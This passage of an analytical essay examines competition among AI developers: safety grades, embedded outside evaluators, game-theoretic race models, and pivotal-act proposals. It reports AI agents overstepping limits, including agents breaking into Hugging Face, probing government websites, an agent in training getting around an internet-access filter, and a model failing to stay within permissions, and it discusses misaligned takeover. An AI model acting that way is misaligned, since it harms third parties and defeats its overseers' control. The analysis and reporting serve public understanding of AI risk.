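The changes since the winter 2025 edition fit poorly with the idea of a race to the top. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta improved its overall grade. Grades fell for OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek, and stayed the same for the other three. If Anthropic were leading the others to improve, one would expect the gap to narrow, at least over several years. But the editions are only half a year apart, and the institute had added indicators on military use and serious incidents, which may have lowered some grades.

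OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader range of tests and used more outside testers. One reviewer complained that Anthropic had no independent audit. Even the company with the best overall record can therefore have something to copy from a rival.

The grades have other limits. The institute relies mainly on what companies disclose and can't verify their claims. It also campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met. Mistral, which publishes open models, told AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey, so some of their low grades may reflect missing answers as well as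 poor practice.

### Embedded evaluators

The clearest recent case of imitation began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. This was the only step of his pacing plan that Anthropic would take alone. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk wrote "Dario is right" but didn't commit xAI to anything specific.

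Carrying out the promise proved harder. Before the first agreements, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic later became more open in the talks, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

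| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrowly defined redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months, who may interview approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
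| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Saved versions of the model, training data and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with selected models, test results and researchers | Findings, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
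| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI hasn't defined | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Anthropic's arrangement has limits too. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. But METR's terms at Anthropic are much closer to the original promise than anything at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, though such checks were a main purpose of the idea. He still thinks the work is valuable.

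The disputed details determine what an assessor can discover. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack messages, and that conversations with employees help assessors find their blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo Research can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its limits essential to the deal.

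OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees, who say the company is retreating from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called the pledge "just an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company under investigation shouldn't set the terms.

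Altman's speed supports Amodei's theory. OpenAI copied the announcement within hours, and Altman made his promise before the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement of 29 September in which companies pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators. But OpenAI was also under pressure after the Hugging Face attack, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that it has since tied the programme to the Accord. OpenAI took two months to put a weaker version into practice.

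Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, doubts that even the stronger version can work without the law. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have power because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that poorly paid evaluators will eventually apply for jobs at the companies they inspect, while well-paid ones will depend on the companies' backers. He compares these evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

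Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admits the bank comparison is imperfect and says evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it for money. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to models. This answers part of Karpf's worry about salaries but not his point about power, since Anthropic chose METR and no law stops the company from ending the arrangement. Amodei now wants Congress to require embedded evaluators.

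### When companies copy weaker promises

Companies can copy each other's exceptions as easily as their safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Ten months later Anthropic replaced its unconditional promise to pause with one that depends partly on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause commitments. One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

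The dates don't prove that OpenAI's change caused Anthropic's, but each company can now use the others' weak policies to excuse its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

Anthropic made a smaller retreat in May 2025. It had promised in 2023 to define its fourth risk level by the time it reached the third, but it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without fully defining the fourth. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy does define the abilities that would trigger the fourth level. However, the company had dropped the more specific warning tests in the original promise.

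### Safety as a selling point

Some critics think Anthropic talks about safety because it is good for business. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history. Karpf adds that the rules Amodei proposes would oblige competitors to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports a similar view from others, that he wants to shape AI to his liking and shut out the competition.

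Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, has heard people call the September essay a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale. He considers Amodei mostly honest, partly because Amodei was calling for regulation long before he had the power to influence it. The lost Pentagon contract and the six-week training delay are also evidence against a marketing ploy, because both were expensive, though Anthropic announced the delay only after investors had bought their shares.

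Amodei wants "market-like forces" to make responsible behaviour profitable, so his theory doesn't need anyone to be selfless, and a company that profits from its reputation for safety is doing what the theory predicts. But recruits, customers and investors can't observe the chance of a catastrophe. They see published policies, named partners and public promises. Competition for their approval therefore rewards companies for appearing safe, which often takes less money than making their systems safe. One of the institute's reviewers made a related charge of "safety-washing", in which companies sell their products as safer than the alternatives although the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

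### Why imitation doesn't prove that risk fell

If every developer copied Anthropic completely, the institute's grades for the whole industry would be a C+ overall and a D+ for existential safety, the category that covers plans for controlling very powerful AI. Its reviewers called existing efforts in that category "entirely inadequate". They questioned two popular research programmes, the study of models' internal workings and the monitoring of their written reasoning, arguing that detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. Spreading a safeguard that doesn't work may even do harm by making companies overconfident.

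Faster development can outweigh the benefit of a safeguard that works. If the safeguard halves the chance that any one model causes a serious accident, but companies build three times as many dangerous models, the expected number of accidents rises by half, even though every company has become more careful.

Better evidence would be a rival adopting a burdensome practice before any law required it, and keeping it even when it delayed a product. Outsiders would also need to see whether the practice changed what the company did. OpenAI and Transluce plan to try this partly in early 2027, through a further assessment of about eight weeks in which Transluce would learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

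## How competition changes the risk

The earlier break-even calculation took the extra danger from haste as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition produces that danger. The developers in the model would all prefer to be careful, but each cuts safety work for fear that another will finish first.

### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's level of safety. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

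In the model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and is the same for all teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by L. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − L. Winning that way is worth about s − L to the runner-up, because that is its chance of avoiding disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − L, which simplifies to:

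s ≤ L/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of L/e, or 1 if its lead, L, is larger than e.

With the teams' skills unchanged and a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 gives the leader a safety level of 0.4 and a 60 per cent risk of disaster. Raising enmity to 1 lowers safety to 0.2 and increases the risk to 80 per cent. Lowering enmity to 0.25 reduces the risk to 20 per cent.

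Armstrong and colleagues then average over all the leads that might occur. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters a great deal compared with cutting corners. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is the maximum divided by n + 1. If the maximum equals e, the leader's average safety is 1/(n + 1), and the average risk is:

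1 − 1/(n + 1)

The risk is 67 per cent for two teams, 75 per cent for three and 83 per cent for five. In this case, a newcomer raises the risk even if it behaves exactly like the others, because the leader usually has a smaller lead when more teams compete.

The model has a less obvious result about information. Teams are safest when none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. The paper's formulas give these risks when every team has an enmity of 1:

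| Teams | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |

When capabilities are public, two closely matched teams know they are close and cut their precautions as a result. OpenAI's proposal that companies publish figures on their models' progress would give rivals this knowledge. But the paper considers only knowledge of capabilities. A company that could check that its rivals were keeping up their precautions might feel less pressure to drop its own.

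### When each side thinks the other is dangerous

People who make the good guy argument usually think their rivals are dangerous, and in the model that belief increases the danger. A team that expects a rival to use AI to dominate everyone else places almost no value on the rival's success, so the team's enmity is close to 1.

How careful the leader can be depends on what the runner-up decides, and so on how much the runner-up fears the leader. A careful American company ahead of a Chinese one could take more precautions if China didn't expect America to abuse a victory. Amodei made China harder to reassure in 2024, when he urged democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites the phrase as a reason for America's adversaries to feel threatened.

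Distrust of a rival's competence raises the risk in the same way as hostility. If the runner-up thinks the leader's precautions are only half as effective as its own, letting the leader win looks less attractive. With a small change to the calculation to include this doubt, an enmity of 0.5 has the same effect as one of 0.75. With a lead of 0.2, the risk rises from 60 to 73 per cent, even if the leader's precautions work perfectly well. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had this kind of doubt about the companies ahead of them.

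The model also implies that a careful leader that races to keep a worse company from winning can create more risk than if it had let that company win. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 again, if the leader insists on complete safety whatever happens, the runner-up can overtake it by reducing its own safety to just below 0.8. The risk is then about 20 per cent. If the leader races to stay in front, the risk is 80 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this case because they look only for equilibria, in which each team does the best it can for itself given what the others do, and a leader with an enmity of 1 would never choose to lose.

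The case for racing depends on why the rival is careless. If it cuts safety only because of the competition, a leader that stops competing allows it to be more careful. If it would take no precautions regardless, then in the model letting it win guarantees a disaster, and it is better for even a hurried leader to win. Anthropic's claim that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if it paused assumes a rival close to the second kind. A third team also weakens the case for stopping, because if the leader stops, the other two may be close enough to race each other.

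### What the race model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues suggest several refinements to their model, such as letting enmity vary between pairs of teams and making information about capabilities vaguer. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, commenters pointed out that the model has no government regulator and that developers might need some kinds of safety for their AI to be useful at all. The model also has only one decisive moment, so nobody can learn from a smaller accident. Nor can a company make its rivals safer by publishing a safety method. The model's percentages are illustrations of how the incentives work, not forecasts.

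At the model's highest level of enmity, losing to a rival is exactly as bad as a catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the harm from a catastrophe vary separately, so a country can expect nothing good from its rival's victory and still think a catastrophe would be far worse. In this second model, two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and racing is assumed to carry a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers.

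If both states fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race, and the temptation to race is strongest when they are almost level. If catastrophe looks bad enough, both pause. In some cases between these two, each state would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and would otherwise race. Sometimes the leading state prefers to pause, but the trailing state prefers to race because it sees a small chance of overtaking. Companies worry about this situation when they say a pause would let someone reckless take the lead. But an uncontrolled superintelligence would harm the trailing state too, so if the expected harm is great enough, that state also does better by pausing.

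The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Its mathematics doesn't establish how much governments fear a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls as signs that this fear is growing, but they concede the room for a stable moratorium currently looks limited.

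### Whether racing is in a country's own interest

The view that a country should race rests on four assumptions, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*:

1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. Controlling AGI before competitors do gives a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority large enough to dominate everyone else.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
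4. Some other country is already racing or is likely to.

On these assumptions, the choice looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Each country is better off racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The two philosophers begin with a table of payoffs that expresses this view and revise it as their argument proceeds. These are the payoffs to one country, with higher numbers better:

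| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They assign a lower payoff to both sides racing because they see several independent ways AGI could cause a catastrophe. A misaligned system could take over. A small group could misuse an aligned one, or a frightened rival could start a preventive war. Rapid disruption could wear down institutions until they collapse, and people could gradually hand over so much to AI that they lose control without any revolt. Technical alignment alone solves only the first problem. The others also need laws, treaties and social changes, which take more time than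 a race allows.

Anthropic claims that safety researchers need frontier models to study, and supporters of racing add that these models can also help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept some of this. But if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one arrives. Many safety techniques are also of little use to a developer that can't slow down. For example, testing whether a model is dangerous does little good if nobody will hold the model back when it fails the test.

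A country gains less from racing alone because being first may not be enough to dominate. If progress is gradual, a small lead might bring only a modest military benefit, and the country might need AI many generations better than its rival's. The rival could also steal the leading model. The paper puts AI companies' security at about level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means keeping out the best-resourced state hackers. If theft failed, the rival could try sabotage or even missile strikes.

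In the third row of the table, a country never does worse by racing than by holding back. The two choices are equally good if its rival holds back, and racing is better if its rival races. Only the last revision changes this, by raising the value of mutual restraint to 5. The game then becomes a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, in which each side's best choice is to do what it expects the other to do. The argument against racing therefore depends heavily on cooperation being possible and bringing large benefits of its own.

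Even in the last row, a country facing a rival that is certain to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do in that case. They argue that no rival is certain to race regardless of what other countries do, and that a country can make a race more likely by starting to race itself.

Katzke and Futerman also conclude that countries face a trust dilemma, but they start from the assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. They argue that if these assumptions hold, a race is extremely dangerous even for the country that is ahead.

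If one country is about to gain the power to disable everyone else's nuclear weapons, its rivals have a strong reason to attack first. It could avoid an attack only if the rivals didn't understand what was coming, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race themselves. If they didn't understand what was coming, there would be no reason to race. They would probably know about the project, because it would need data centres, chips and energy on a scale that is hard to hide. If they expected to win, the race would have to be very close, which would leave no time to spare for safety.

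A country that avoided war would still have to control a system stronger than every army in the world. AI would give a country a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which would also leave researchers the least time to develop controls. If the country succeeded in controlling the system, whoever was in charge of it could overpower the country's own courts and parliament as easily as a foreign army. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but an American victory could also end the democracy he wants to protect.

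How much trust a country needs before holding back depends heavily on the numbers assumed. In the last row of the table above, a country should hold back as long as it thinks its rival is less than two-thirds likely to race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the threshold is much lower. The United States expects a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States regards Chinese domination as being as bad as losing control, it will build. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China going ahead below 10 per cent. Both examples are only illustrations, but they show that two governments could agree a race is terrible and still end up in one.

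### War, defeat and loss of control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country that races could be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of its own AI. States have faced the first two dangers in many arms races. The third is new, and it would threaten the winner as well as the loser. Two of the three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the paper develops their earlier case and does not independently confirm it.

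They make more cautious claims about war than Katzke and Futerman do. Governments may regard superintelligence as science fiction until very late, which would make them slow to attack a rival's project. America and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither seems likely to start a war over research that looks harmless. But that could change if one side saw the other's AI improving very rapidly. A race could also worsen an existing dispute, especially the one over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. And because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, each side might enter a crisis believing it was stronger.

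Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and they note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance comes almost entirely from American-associated actors, including technology companies that benefit from it. This evidence concerns a government's intentions, so it doesn't show that companies aren't racing, and the history of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI suggests that they are. But the evidence weakens the excuse that an American company must hurry because China has already decided to race.

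### Whether a bigger lead buys safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known reply to these arguments in 2024. He thought the United States should compete fiercely because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". It could "cash in" part of its lead when necessary, for example by putting extra work into alignment while AI was improving fastest. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

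Aschenbrenner is right that a leader who is well ahead can be more careful than one with a rival close behind, and the race model supports this part of his argument. In the model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety. With an enmity of 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 80 to 50 per cent.

Racing may not produce a comfortable lead. If the rival speeds up by the same amount, both sides have less time and neither is further ahead. Trying to get ahead can also frighten the rival and increase enmity. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 but enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. A large lead can lower the risk of an accident by giving the leader time for safety work, but according to Katzke and Futerman's argument about war, it also gives the rival the most reason to attack.

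Rendall and colleagues add that a lead helps only if whoever holds it uses the extra time for safety. Aschenbrenner assumed that the American government would care about a safety regime. But the Trump administration has declared that it wants global dominance in AI, and Rendall and colleagues think it has shown little concern about alignment. Anthropic has at least promised in writing to use a lead for safety by delaying under certain conditions.

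Supporters of speed can also reply that, even without rivals, each year of delay keeps people from the cures and much greater wealth that aligned AGI could bring. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge this as a reason for faster development. But it favours speed only to the extent that moving faster doesn't make the AGI less likely to be aligned.

### What experts expect from competition

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate the risks anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems.

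The experts gave competition an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. They estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that competition would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks. With practical, cost-effective measures, their estimate fell to 7 per cent. This was one of the largest reductions for any risk, so the experts apparently don't think a dangerous race is inevitable.

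"Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, a much lower threshold than the end of civilisation. The researchers deliberately didn't specify the new measures, so each expert could imagine different ones. They also warn that a risk with a high starting estimate has more room to fall. Competition also overlaps with other risks on the list. If a company rushed out a model that someone then used for a devastating cyberattack, the same harm could count under both headings. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) avoids this double counting by treating races as a "risk amplifier" that makes other dangers more likely and more severe.

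### Shortened tests

The ratings are expert opinion. The clearest evidence of what companies do under pressure is how much time they allow for safety tests. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. Some employees felt the company had not properly followed its new testing process. OpenAI said the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

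The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but two years later some had less than a week to examine o3. People familiar with the process attributed the shorter testing time to competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

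Both reports rely heavily on unnamed insiders, and faster tests aren't always worse. Automated tests can repeat known checks in hours, but they are less likely to replace a person who spends two months looking for an ability nobody thought to check for. Anthropic had a related problem, though without any accusation of cutting corners, when more powerful models became available before its longer laboratory studies had finished. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would expect this from faster development.

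### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, two closely competing companies halted some of their work, which teams in the race model would hardly ever do in their position. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

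OpenAI went further the following month. On 20 September an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. The Press Trust of India reported this sequence in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

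On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was permitted to do. Unlike a short break in training, shelving the model meant that OpenAI gave up a product while its rivals were still releasing theirs.

The simple model doesn't explain these decisions well because the only failure it includes is a final disaster. OpenAI had smaller failures first, and they harmed OpenAI itself. A company whose agents break into another business faces angry customers and official investigations long before extinction becomes a concern. An agent that exceeds its permissions is also a poor product, as the LessWrong commenters' point about useful AI suggests. In such cases, a company can have a selfish reason to be careful even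 when a rival is close behind.

That reason is weaker for dangers that don't show up in advance. If a model behaved well in tests and caused serious harm only later, its developer would have no early embarrassing incident to react to but would face the same pressure from competitors. The August pauses also lasted only weeks, and the two companies' restrictions came close together, so neither had to stand still for long while the other moved ahead. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next flagship model by at least six weeks is somewhat harder to explain this way, because no accident forced it, but a company could still expect to keep its place at the frontier after a six-week delay.

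## One aligned system that stops the rest

The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, and the companies that paused stayed roughly level with their rivals. In the most ambitious version of the good guy argument, a careful developer gets far enough ahead to end the competition for good. The plan has four steps:

1. The developer gains a lead over everyone else.
2. It spends part of that lead on aligning its system.
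3. The system's abilities give it a decisive strategic advantage.
4. It uses the advantage to keep anyone else from building dangerous AI.

A developer that stopped after the second step would have the first aligned superintelligence, but a careless rival might build a misaligned one a few months later. Any effort to prevent this would also have to last. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, so the leading developer would have to watch more and more people over time.

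### Bostrom, Goertzel and Yudkowsky

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means enough superiority for complete world domination. In his account, whether the leading project gets this advantage depends mostly on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the transition takes days, the leader will probably finish it before the next project has begun its own. If it takes decades, ideas leak out and others catch up. For anything in between, the size of the lead matters. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and a lead that long would easily outlast a transition of several months.

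Bostrom also points out that a country can have such an advantage and not use it. The United States had the only atomic bombs for those four years and did not attack the Soviet programme. Bostrom describes how one project could come to rule the world, but doesn't recommend trying. He argues that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

In a 2012 article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described in more detail what the winning system might do. His "AI Nanny" would delay superintelligence until people understood it better. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people but not vastly so, with access to surveillance systems all over the world and control of a huge number of robots. It would work to abolish disease and scarcity, and prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its other goals. Its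 designers would build in strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, quickly making itself smarter, or doing anything most people would oppose. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel explored this as something humanity might come to want, but did not campaign for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the main source of the term "pivotal act", a single action by the first powerful aligned AI that prevents anyone from later building a dangerous one. His usual example is destroying all the world's graphics processors, which he says illustrates the scale of action needed and isn't what he would do. In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", he argued that no weak system could perform a pivotal act, and that any system able to stop every other developer could also kill everyone if its alignment failed. Its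 developer would therefore have to get alignment right before using it. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can do this soon, and he now campaigns for an international halt to development.

None of these three writers is telling an AI company to take over the world. The people who most clearly endorse gaining and keeping a lead want a country, or a group of countries, to do it.

### Democracies ahead of autocracies

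In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" strategy, a term the research institute RAND also uses. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) quotes the central passage of the proposal.

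Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published a few months earlier, gives the national version of this argument. He expected the American government to take over the development of superintelligence in some form, and wanted it to stay well ahead of China. He thought a lead of even a year or two could be as decisive as the technological gap between the American-led coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. That November, a commission of the United States Congress also recommended a race, asking Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI (Tegmark, 2024, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*).

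Amodei still worries about China more than any other country. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he calls China second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, sets the goal of a 12 to 24 month lead by 2028. The company thinks this is possible if the United States blocks the methods Chinese developers use to keep up. Some smuggle American chips or rent them in data centres abroad. Others use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one.

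The paper supports its preference for American developers with some evidence that they take more care with safety. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of the previous year. American government testers found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures concern misuse and don't show whether either country could align a superintelligence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because they would weaken some of its competitors.

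Anthropic now claims smaller benefits from a lead than Aschenbrenner did. It expects a continuing contest, and says that calling the competition a race wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won. The lead it hopes for would give democracies time to set rules and the United States leverage in negotiations with China. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, that leverage would let the United States ask its rivals to stop but not force them to.

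### The lead as a budget

A careful developer loses some of its lead if alignment delays it more than it delays a rival. If the developer is 4 months ahead and alignment delays it 12 months more than a careless rival, it finishes 8 months behind. Safety work done alongside other development doesn't reduce the lead, and if the rival also stops for safety work, the careful developer regains some of the lost time.

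The lead also has to cover the time it takes to use the system. Suppose a country is 12 months ahead and needs 9 months for alignment and another 6 to turn its AI into a military advantage. Its rival will have an equally powerful system 3 months before the country is ready to prevent it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) estimated that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. He thinks the time would be useful because researchers can learn how AI goes wrong by studying current models, which he doesn't believe they could have done with the weaker models of 2023. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI speeds up the safety research.

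Measured leads are much shorter. Thezvi's *AI #195* notes that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a capability index from the research institute Epoch AI, though Fable stayed three points ahead on another index. Google says that Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Which model ranks first therefore depends partly on the test. Amodei estimates that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

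In May 2026 Epoch put the best open-weight models about four months behind the frontier. Later estimates of China's lag are somewhat longer. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* found that the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates the lag at six to seven months.

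The table shows where a careful leader would finish if its rival did not slow down at all:

| Lead at the start | After 12 extra months on alignment | After 24 extra months |
|---|---|---|
| None (the top two American companies on Epoch's index) | 12 months behind | 24 months behind |
| 4 months (frontier over open-weight models) | 8 months behind | 20 months behind |
| 6.5 months (United States over China) | 5.5 months behind | 17.5 months behind |
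| 12 months (the top of Amodei's range for China) | Level | 12 months behind |
| 24 months (the top of Anthropic's goal for 2028) | 12 months ahead | Level |

Even the longest lead that Anthropic hopes for would only just cover the upper end of Amodei's estimate, leaving no time to turn the aligned system into an advantage. If Lifland is right that many years are needed, every lead in the table is far too short.

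American companies also share the national lead over China, so they could use it for alignment work only by slowing down together. If Anthropic alone took six months to work on alignment, China might not pass it, but OpenAI and Google probably would. A single company planning a pivotal act has almost no lead of its own to use, which is presumably why Amodei called Anthropic's delay of six weeks "very substantial".

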